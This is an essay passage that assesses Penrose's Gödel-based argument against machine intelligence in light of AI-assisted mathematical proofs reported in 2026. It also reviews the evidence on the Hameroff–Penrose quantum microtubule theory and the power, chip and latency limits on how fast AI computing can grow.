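Feferman, a logician at Stanford, found many technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose did not clearly distinguish consistency from a stronger condition, credited another logician with one of Gödel's results, and claimed that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added as an axiom. Feferman's counterexample starts with ordinary arithmetic and adds the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting system is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. Its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent, which implies that arithmetic is consistent. Adding the Gödel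 sentence therefore makes the system inconsistent, because it contradicts the false axiom.

Feferman did not think these errors alone defeated Penrose's case. But his counterexample describes a reasoner who never contradicts herself until she starts to believe that she is consistent, and Chalmers found a similar problem in a better argument of Penrose's.

### Penrose's new argument

The new argument does not require anyone to inspect F. In Chalmers's simplified version, a mathematician reasons like this:

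1. Assume that I am F, meaning that F captures my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so on this assumption I know that F is sound. Adding the true statement "I am F" gives a larger system, F′, which is also sound.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But since I am F and am using the assumption that I am F, I can prove only what F′ can.
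6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

This would show only that nobody can know that she is F. That would still be striking, because brain scientists could then never discover which program a mathematician's brain runs.

Chalmers at first saw no obvious flaw. After discussions with Daryl McCullough, he came to think the problem was in the words "I know that I am sound". The problem arises for a reasoner who knows what she believes, draws simple conclusions from it, and considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would also believe that she believed it, and would contradict herself. She can work this out, so she knows that if she is consistent, she does not believe the sentence, and it is therefore true. If she is also certain that she is consistent, she concludes that the sentence is true, and so believes it and contradicts herself.

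This derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a program, so a mind that used non-computable physics would fall into the same contradiction if it were certain of its own consistency. Penrose found a real contradiction but wrongly blamed it on the assumption that the mind is computable, rather than on this certainty. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but cannot know it beyond doubt.

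Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examined the logic required for Penrose's new argument. Logicians usually avoid paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" by arranging statements in levels and letting each level describe only the truth of the levels below it. Penrose's argument doesn't fit into levels because it needs a single notion of truth, and a single notion of what people can in principle prove, that also apply to statements about truth and provability. Koellner studied a natural system of this kind, called DTK. Gödel's either/or conclusion can be proved in DTK, but neither half of it can be proved or refuted there, and Penrose's argument is invalid.

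Koellner found that this remains true under stronger assumptions about provability, and he gives reasons to expect that it would hold under any plausible change to the theory of truth. A defender of Penrose could still look for a different theory, but would have to justify it without relying on the conclusion it supports. The same principles cannot prove that the mind is a machine either. The Lucas–Penrose argument fails because of an unsupported premise, and its conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

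### AI's mathematical results in 2026

The formal argument implies little about how well computers can do mathematics. A sound program cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, but it might still prove every theorem that mathematicians care about. Penrose's wider view is easier to test, because if mathematicians depend on a kind of understanding that computation cannot provide, computers should do badly on problems that need deep new ideas.

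He also used examples from chess. In *Shadows of the Mind* he printed a position in which an unbroken wall of pawns protects White from a much stronger Black army. A decent player sees that White can draw by leaving the wall alone. Deep Thought, a leading chess computer of the time, used a pawn to capture a rook, which opened the wall and ruined White's position. This was a weakness in search programs, but one of them, Deep Blue, beat the world champion three years after the book came out.

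The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder test. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and this estimate is wrong by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. For a trillion, that square root is a million. The hypothesis is also close to the subject of Gödel's 1951 lecture, because mathematicians showed in the 1970s that it is equivalent to the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

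On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a more general version of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, he wrote no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

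The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified the proof of the original hypothesis the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

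The checking also shows how mathematicians come to trust a formal system. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that bugs in Lean had once allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that the soundness of its underlying logic was uncertain. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but that guarantee relies on set theory. Nobody resolved the uncertainty by simply seeing that the logic is consistent. Proofs that rely on another system are normal practice in logic, according to Feferman, where people show that one system is consistent if another, more trusted system is. The resulting confidence can be very well founded, but it falls short of the certainty that Penrose's new argument needs.

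Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for months. By his own account, the search began in a simpler setting, and he steered it towards another that might let them combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current AI could not have solved it alone. A follower of Penrose could therefore say that the understanding came from Alpöge.

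That reply is harder to defend for the next result. VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, and at 20 by 20 each quantity combines about 2.4 × 10^18 products. A shortcut gives the determinant in about 5,000 arithmetic steps. The conjecture is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that for an n by n table, the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of n.

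Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that an internal research version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps is at least 2 raised to some multiple of (log n)^(4/3). This eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than k log n for every k. OpenAI's proof, which also comes with a Lean version, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result the year's most important in the field so far.

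Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs end with a diagonal argument. A diagonal argument constructs something that differs from every item on a list, and Gödel used one to build his sentence. AI systems have therefore made original use of the technique that Lucas and Penrose relied on to argue against machine intelligence.

OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture the next day. The conjecture concerns how many edges one has to walk along to get from one corner of a many-sided solid to another, in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that a solid with n faces in d dimensions never needs more than n − d steps. For a cube this gives 6 − 3 = 3, which is the number of steps between opposite corners. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a solid that needs 5% more, so researchers asked whether some polynomial in n and d always limits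 the number. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that they disagreed about the likely answer.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in a 57-page paper, with a proof checked in Lean. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much its researchers steered the model. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) describes major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, many of them on questions he had posed or studied.

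The amount of human guidance varies a lot. Torres reports that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. In November, three computer scientists published a faster method for a classic problem about networks. They wrote that their main ideas came entirely from AI, and that they had checked and simplified the argument. Expert steering may have been essential for the Riemann hypothesis, but it can't explain all the results.

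These results count heavily against the idea that mathematical research needs something computers lack, though they don't contradict Gödel's theorem or show that computers can do everything mathematicians can. Feferman, who rejected Penrose's argument but shared his doubts about machines, pointed out that mathematicians do not find proofs by mechanically listing every derivation. They rely on insight and educated guesses, which he thought took an understanding machines could not have. He was right about mathematicians, but language models do not list every derivation either. They propose arguments that look promising but are often wrong, and can use a checker such as Lean to find the mistakes.

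### Aaronson's assessment

On 1 September, before any of these three proofs appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that Penrose's claim about AI is incorrect and that most experts agree. He wrote that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. He also wrote that the models can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people, even though their developers never had to build in anything about self-reference. He compared this with electronic computers, which can run programs on their own code without being specially designed to.

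His point about self-reference is a better objection to Douglas Hofstadter than to Penrose. Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had led many readers to expect self-reference to be the key to intelligence. Penrose held that no program, however it was designed, could grasp what mathematicians grasp. But the success of these models weakens Penrose's case for new physics. He inferred non-computable processes in the brain from what mathematicians can do, and digital computers now do much of the same work without such processes.

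Aaronson writes that, for all anyone knows, Penrose could even be right that consciousness has something to do with exotic physics that digital computers cannot use.

### Proof without understanding

A defender can still say that these machines prove theorems without understanding them. De Toffoli and Duede make a related complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that mathematicians should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By this standard, 17 million lines of code that nobody can follow are a poor proof, even if every line is correct. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he expects to take years.

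But people's difficulty in following a proof is no evidence about what the machine understands, just as a student's confusion is no evidence about what the teacher understands. Not every AI proof is so hard to follow, either. Aaronson could describe the broad strategy of the VP ≠ VNP papers a day after they appeared.

Whether the machine understands depends on what "understanding" means. If it means being able to explain an idea, use it in a new setting and notice when an argument goes wrong, then tests can measure it, and current models have a good deal of it. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

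If understanding means the conscious experience of seeing why something is true, no list of theorems can show that a machine has it. This position is coherent and close to what Penrose means by conscious understanding. But Gödel's theorem doesn't support it, because the theorem concerns what a system can prove and has no bearing on what it experiences. The new physics also no longer has a clear purpose. Chalmers asked in 1995 why quantum processes in the brain should give rise to consciousness any more than computation does, and found no answer in Penrose's book.

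## The claim that the brain works by quantum physics

Having concluded that the brain uses non-computable physics, Penrose looked for a place in the brain where it could happen. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested microtubules, the protein tubes that hold cells in shape. The two men have developed the idea since the mid-1990s under the name orchestrated objective reduction. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) set it out in detail in *Consciousness in the universe*.

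### From superposition to consciousness

Quantum mechanics has two rules for how things change. A particle left alone follows Schrödinger's equation, which allows it to be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. When somebody measures the particle, it jumps at random to one of the two, a change physicists call collapse. Experiments have confirmed both rules many times, but physicists disagree about what causes collapse.

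Penrose and, independently, the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi proposed that gravity causes the collapse of a quantum superposition. Mass curves space and time, so an object in two places at once would produce two slightly different curvatures. Penrose thinks such a state is unstable and lasts on average about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π (about 10^-34 joule-seconds) and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. By this formula, a single electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, but the superposition of a 10-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10^-43 seconds.

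A nerve cell contains about a billion molecules of tubulin, the protein that forms microtubules. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that a tubulin can be in a superposition of two electrical or magnetic states, which shifts its atomic nuclei by a few times 10^-15 metres, about the width of a nucleus. They wanted a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, to match the brain waves of about 40 cycles a second that accompany consciousness. This requires an E of about 4 × 10^-33 joules. One carbon nucleus contributes about 10^-47 joules, so they estimate that 2 × 10^10 tubulins must take part. If one tubulin in a thousand took part, 20,000 nerve cells would have to share a single quantum state.

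According to the theory, a moment of conscious experience occurs when this state collapses, and the resulting tubulin states influence whether the cells fire.

| Step in the theory | Status |
|---|---|
| Particles and molecules can be in superposition | Established physics |
| Gravity makes a superposition collapse after about ħ/E | Conjecture |
| Nerve cells contain about a billion tubulins each | Established biology |
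| Tubulins in many cells share a quantum state until gravity makes it collapse | Conjecture |
| The collapse produces conscious experience | Conjecture |
| The collapse selects its outcome in a non-computable way | Conjecture, with no equation |

Only the last step conflicts with the idea that a computer could do what a brain does. Hameroff and Penrose describe the process before the collapse as algorithmic. The moment of collapse is random in the present form of the gravity proposal, and the outcome is random in standard quantum theory. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that new physics, rather than chance, selects the outcome, but they do not give a law for it.

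### Tegmark's calculation and the reply

A superposition lasts only as long as nothing around it responds to which state it is in. If an ion is in two places at once, a water molecule that hits it will bounce differently depending on where the ion is. After the collision, the ion behaves as if it were in one place or the other. Physicists call this decoherence, and engineers work hard to prevent it in quantum computers, often by cooling them almost to absolute zero.

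In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly decoherence would destroy a quantum superposition in the brain. When a nerve cell fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a cell in a superposition of firing and not firing would have about a million ions both inside and outside it. A single collision would be enough to destroy the superposition. Each ion collides with something about once every 10^-14 seconds, so the first collision among the million comes after about 10^-20 seconds. Even without collisions, the electrical pull of nearby ions would destroy the superposition in about 10^-19 seconds.

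For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a change in electrical polarisation that travels along the tube. A kink in two places at once would pull on a nearby ion in two different ways. His formula for the time this takes to destroy the superposition is

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (gNq²s),

where a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, k Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, g the constant in the law of electrical force, N the number of electron charges in the kink, q the charge of an electron and s the distance between the kink's two positions. With about a thousand charges and a separation of 24 nanometres (the width of the tube), the result is 10^-13 seconds. A nerve cell takes about a millisecond to fire, ten billion times as long.

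Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed a model nobody was defending. They accepted his result for whole nerve cells, since their theory does not need a cell to be both firing and not firing at once. For microtubules, they replaced his separation of 24 nanometres with the width of an atomic nucleus, about ten million times smaller. They also treated tubulin as a dipole, whose positive and negative charges partly cancel, and assumed that the surrounding fluid weakens electrical forces tenfold. These changes raised the estimated time before the quantum state is lost to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds.

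That is still too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. To reach 10 to 100 milliseconds, they assumed that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and orders the water near them, keeping disturbances ten times further away. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply could maintain the quantum state, as a power supply does in a laser.

Hagan and colleagues' smaller separation is a fair correction, because a critic should use the theory's own numbers, but the rest of their argument is much weaker. They cite evidence that actin gels form and that water near microtubules is partly ordered, but no evidence that these effects protect a quantum state at body temperature. Their calculation also uses the dipole of a single tubulin, while the theory requires 2 × 10^10 tubulins in one state. If a different ion disturbs each tubulin, Tegmark's method shortens the time by a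 factor of about 140,000, the square root of that number, which reduces even a tenth of a second to less than a microsecond.

Hagan and colleagues also point out that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions shorter-lived at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters see. This is a defect, but it comes from an assumption that favours the quantum-brain theory. Tegmark assumed that the position of the disturbing ion was as definite as quantum mechanics allows. A less definite position, which is more realistic in warm tissue, would destroy the superposition faster. A 2004 recalculation, *Quantum Models of Mind*, gave 10^-9 seconds for one kind of disturbance and 10^-16 seconds for another, both far below the times in the reply.

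By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose had revised their theory so that quantum states could be shorter-lived. Two vibrations at slightly different frequencies produce a slow beat, like two piano strings slightly out of tune. Vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would beat 40 times a second, so a quantum state might need to last only about 10^-8 seconds. But a collapse time 2.5 million times shorter requires 2.5 million times as much gravitational energy. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that about a billion nerve cells would have to take part, which works out to 5% of the tubulins in each cell instead of 0.1%. The revision therefore requires a much larger quantum state, which is easier to disturb.

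They support the shorter time with experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which found that microtubules conduct electricity unusually well at certain frequencies. In *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) consider the group's later work on living nerve cells important, but say independent researchers still need to establish whether such effects meet the theory's conditions in an intact brain.

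### Tests of gravity-related collapse

Diósi went further than Penrose by writing an equation for how collapse happens. In his version, random collapses constantly jostle all matter very slightly, which makes charged particles give off radiation. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for this radiation. The team ran a germanium detector for about 62 days in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock above blocks nearly all cosmic rays.

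The amount of radiation the theory predicts depends on how widely it spreads out the mass of each nucleus. It has to spread the mass somewhat, because E would be infinite for a point mass. Penrose had suggested using the actual quantum spread of the nuclei, which in this crystal was about 5 × 10^-12 metres. With that value, Diósi's equation predicts roughly 140,000 extra events in the energy range the team studied. The detector recorded 576 events, and ordinary radioactivity explained an estimated 506. The spread therefore had to be at least 5.4 × 10^-11 metres, more than ten times Penrose's value. XENONnT, a xenon detector built to look for dark matter, has since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10^-10 metres.

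Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Diósi and members of the 2021 team, explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that the experiment ruled out Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's value for the spread. It did not test Penrose's collapse time by itself, because Penrose's proposal has no equation of motion and so predicts no radiation. A direct test would put a small object in two places at once and measure how long the superposition lasted. Hameroff and Penrose suggest using a crystal about a hundredth of a millimetre across, but nobody has yet carried out such an experiment.

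The results still pose a problem for the microtubule theory. Hameroff and Penrose calculated E by treating each nucleus as a ball with a radius of 2.5 femtometres. If its mass is spread over 4.5 × 10^-10 metres instead, moving it by a few femtometres barely changes the distribution of mass. By a rough calculation, a 25-millisecond collapse would then need far more tubulin than a brain contains. Penrose can avoid this by rejecting Diósi's equation, but he has no equation to replace it.

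### Light and energy in microtubules

Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. When many such molecules are close together, they can share the energy of one photon and release it faster than a single molecule could, a quantum effect called superradiance. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues modelled this effect in structures with more than 100,000 tryptophans, then tested the smaller structures in solution (*Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures*, 2023; published in a journal in 2024).

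They measured the quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample re-emits. Under 280-nanometre light, it was 12.4% for tryptophan alone, 10.6% for separate tubulins and 17.6% for microtubules. At 295 nanometres, the figures were 11.4%, 10.9% and 14.7%. The microtubule figures are less certain because microtubules scatter light, which the team had to correct for. Still, the increase from tubulin to microtubules is what superradiance would produce, and it occurred at ordinary temperatures.

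This is evidence about how microtubules respond to light. It does not show that they store information in quantum states or calculate with them, and the effect does not involve the kind of superposition that gravity is supposed to collapse. Babcock and colleagues speculate that nerve cells might transfer information through this effect, using light from the brain's own metabolism. They did not test this, and they warn that disorder can suppress the effect.

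An earlier experiment measured how far energy travels between tryptophans in microtubules. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the distance was 6.6 nanometres, and it fell to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Supporters of the theory see the drop as a sign that anaesthetics interfere with a quantum process. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin, while the theory requires a state that extends across thousands of cells.

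Theoretical work in 2026 has not closed this gap. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) modelled how quantum states spread through a microtubule and found that realistic disorder breaks up the long-range ones. The events in the model last picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A review, *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026), calls microtubules an "interesting but unresolved" case for research on light and says that claims that they support quantum computation on the scale of thought are speculative.

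### Anaesthetics and microtubule drugs

If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay it. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving such a drug to eight male rats. Before and after treatment, the researchers put each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer after treatment (p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight took longer. The researchers taking the measurements did not know when the rats had received the drug.

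The main weakness is that the treated sessions always came after the untreated ones, so the rats may have developed a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most 40 of the 69 seconds. But four rats tested repeatedly without the drug also took 69 seconds longer in later sessions than in early ones, though over a longer period. And when Khan and colleagues left out eight outlying measurements, the likely size of the main effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, which tolerance could largely explain. A group of rats given dummy injections on the same schedule would have shown whether tolerance was responsible.

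In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, Li, You and Martyn (2025) tested related drugs in mice, with separate control groups. They measured the concentration of isoflurane at which half the mice could no longer right themselves. It was 0.97% in untreated mice and 0.75% in mice given epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study. The treated mice were therefore easier to anaesthetise, the opposite of the predicted effect. Paclitaxel, another microtubule stabiliser, made mice slightly harder to anaesthetise, raising the concentration from 0.98% to 1.05%.

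The leader of the rat study wrote in *Conscious active inference II* that the mouse results "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. Ma and Wang write that they "broadly replicated" the rat study. The mouse results support an interaction, but they don't replicate the direction of the effect, which the theory predicted.

Even a consistent delay would be weak evidence that the brain works by quantum physics. Microtubules carry materials around nerve cells and help them change their connections, so a drug that alters microtubules could affect anaesthesia through ordinary chemistry. Kanaya (2025) describes mice with an altered form of RyR1, a protein that controls the release of calcium inside cells. These mice also resisted isoflurane, and explaining why doesn't require a quantum theory of consciousness.

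A rival quantum proposal, from the physicist Matthew Fisher, has had similar trouble. Fisher suggested that the brain stores quantum information in the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, inside small clusters of calcium and phosphate. This is more physically plausible because nuclei are better protected than electrons. But Ma and Wang report that nobody has observed the quantum links between nuclei that the idea requires. Experimenters also tested two forms of calcium, only one of which has a magnetic nucleus, in anaesthetised mice. Fisher's proposal suggests that their effects should differ, but both made the anaesthesia lighter, with no significant difference between them.

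### What the theory would mean for computers

If the brain uses standard quantum computation, with random collapses, a large enough quantum computer could do the same. A conventional computer could too in principle, using a random-number generator to choose the outcomes of the collapses, but it would be far too slow to be practical. Exactly emulating 2 × 10^10 tubulins in one quantum state would therefore need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

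Even if the brain uses quantum computation, a machine could match its results by a different method. Quantum computers have a large known advantage only on certain problems, most famously finding the prime factors of very large numbers, which people do extremely badly. Nobody has identified a mental task on which a quantum computer in the brain gives people an advantage that ordinary computers cannot match.

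Hameroff's estimates of processing inside nerve cells would make the brain much harder to emulate, even if that processing doesn't involve quantum physics. If each of a billion tubulins in a cell switches ten million times a second, one cell performs 10^16 operations a second. Hameroff and Penrose note that the usual method, which counts signals between cells, gives 10^16 operations a second for the whole brain. With 10^11 cells, the brain would instead perform 10^27. At one FLOP per operation, that is about 500,000 times the peak speed of the largest AI data centre in 2026. Computing power would have to double 19 more times before one site could emulate a brain in this much detail.

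Hameroff and Penrose's estimate is almost certainly far too high as a measure of useful computation. If each operation erased one bit at the Landauer limit, the brain would need at least 3 megawatts, but it runs on 20 watts. A defender could reply that the limit does not apply because quantum evolution erases nothing until the collapse, but Hameroff and Penrose calculated the figure for tubulins that switch between two classical states. They also assumed that every tubulin takes part all the time, and nobody has shown that microtubules compute at all.

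Only non-computable physics would rule out intelligent computers altogether, and none of the experiments provides evidence about it. Even if gravity collapses quantum states in exactly the time Penrose proposes, and microtubules can hold such states for 25 milliseconds, the outcomes could still be random. If they were not random, experimenters would still struggle to show that no program could produce the same pattern, because a program can store any finite list of results.

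The AI systems that proved VP ≠ VNP and completed freelance projects run on transistors. Transistors depend on quantum mechanics, as all matter does, but the systems' programs do not use superpositions. The proof and the projects therefore did not require quantum computation, whatever happens in the brain. Similarly, a ship's navigator can find north without copying the quantum process that some birds may use to sense the Earth's magnetic field.

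A defender of the theory can still suppose that some ability other than mathematics depends on quantum collapse. For this to be a reason to expect machines to fail, the defender would have to name the ability and explain why ordinary computation is not enough for it. If the theory is right only about consciousness, it would still matter to anyone trying to copy a particular person's brain, because a copy without the microtubules might leave out part of the person.

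## Physical limits that still affect when human-level AI arrives

The physical limits that matter most in 2026 concern how fast the supply of computation can grow. Transistors can already do a great deal of intellectual work, but companies need time to buy, power and connect them. These limits affect when human-level AI arrives, but none of them implies that it never will.

### Electricity and grid connections

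Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). In November the agency put the 2030 figure at about 1,000, as Kitson reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Using 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year requires an average of 114 gigawatts.

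It is still only about 3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could eventually supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. The main difficulty is getting hundreds of megawatts to one place within a year or two, rather than a shortage of energy. Before a grid operator connects a large new customer, it must check that the lines and transformers can carry the extra load at the busiest hour. If they can't, somebody has to build new ones. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling, a transmission line in the United States typically takes about ten years and a transformer up to two. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but new power stations had recently waited an average of five years for a connection.

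Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including wind farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting to connect to electricity grids around the world, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects connect in the near term. For example, a data centre might get a connection sooner if it agreed to use less power at peak times.

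Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. This is roughly Britain's peak demand, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). The same article reports that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than the whole region uses at its peak today, although companies will not build all of them.

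Some American developers avoid the queue by burning natural gas on site. But the IEA calculates that they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because turbines sometimes break down and the load can swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. Turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70% in 2025. The agency expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, but only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building.

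IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows investment booming, but its main projection for 2030 is close to the one from 2025 because shortages of equipment and grid connections offset the extra money. This is the best evidence that these bottlenecks matter. The projection is least certain after 2030, when new factories and power lines could allow much faster growth.

### Chips, packaging and memory

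Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and the step with the least capacity limits how many chips can be made. A factory prints the circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory closely enough for data to move between them at the speed needed.

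In 2024, Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, so printing chips was not the bottleneck. Packaging capacity was scarcer, although TSMC planned to increase it that year from about 15,000 wafers a month to about 34,000. By April 2026, memory had also become a serious problem. The IEA reported a shortage that had developed over the previous six months and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027.

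Supply can still jump when a better design goes into production. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A forecast that extends the 2.5-fold rate for several years could therefore be too high or too low.

### Signal delay between chips

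Adding chips does not always shorten a training run. Each step updates the model's parameters using a batch of text, and the next step starts from the updated parameters, so the steps must run one after another. Chips also spend part of each step waiting for signals.

Developers can reduce the number of steps by using bigger batches, but only up to a point. Each batch estimates the best direction of change, as a poll estimates public opinion. Once the batch is large enough to give a good estimate, adding more examples helps little.

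Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres connects data centres across the United States. Light in glass travels at two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so one trip around the loop takes 55 milliseconds. Each training step needs two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million steps. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model can learn from about 1.4 × 10^16 tokens. Developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its training data, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens and comes to 6 × 10^31 FLOP in this case.

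That is 300 times the size of the run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. At 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the same network would need about 14 million steps, and the signals would spend only 17 days in the fibre. Bandwidth limits such a network more tightly than signal delay does, but companies can increase bandwidth by laying more fibres, while they can do little to shorten a delay set by the speed of light.

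Delays also build up inside a single data centre, because each layer of a network has to wait for the one before it. Taking these delays into account, Epoch AI estimated that present designs would limit a training run of practical length to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. The lower figure is about 6,000 times the size of Grok 4's training run, and developers would reach it in the early 2030s if training computation kept growing four- or fivefold a year. Faster connections or methods that tolerate bigger batches would raise the limit. It applies only to a single training run, so it does not stop a company from running millions of copies of the finished model.

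### Room for greater efficiency

If power and chips are scarce, developers can try to get more out of them. In a March 2025 note, Forethought estimated how much they could gain, and described its methods as rough.

It adopts an Epoch AI estimate that the energy efficiency of current types of chips could still improve about 200-fold. This is its most reliable figure because engineers know the technology well, though they may not reach the limit by any particular date.

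A different technology might come close to the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. Forethought assumes that an operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, eight because it returns only one 8-bit number and a few more in the intermediate steps. The limit would then allow 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that present chips achieve 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about a three-million-fold improvement.

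Ten erasures is an optimistic count. With the 512 that Carlsmith cites, the room for improvement falls to about 60,000-fold. Reversible circuits might exceed Forethought's figure if they ever become competitive.

The software estimate is the largest and by far the least certain. It starts from the computation a person's brain does while growing up and learning, about 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years). Forethought compares this with a hypothetical training run of 10^29 FLOP, its guess at the size of GPT-6. If both produced equally capable minds, the brain would be 100,000 times more efficient, or five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study, could learn from better material, and have brains that evolution had to fit inside a skull. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint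 of 12.

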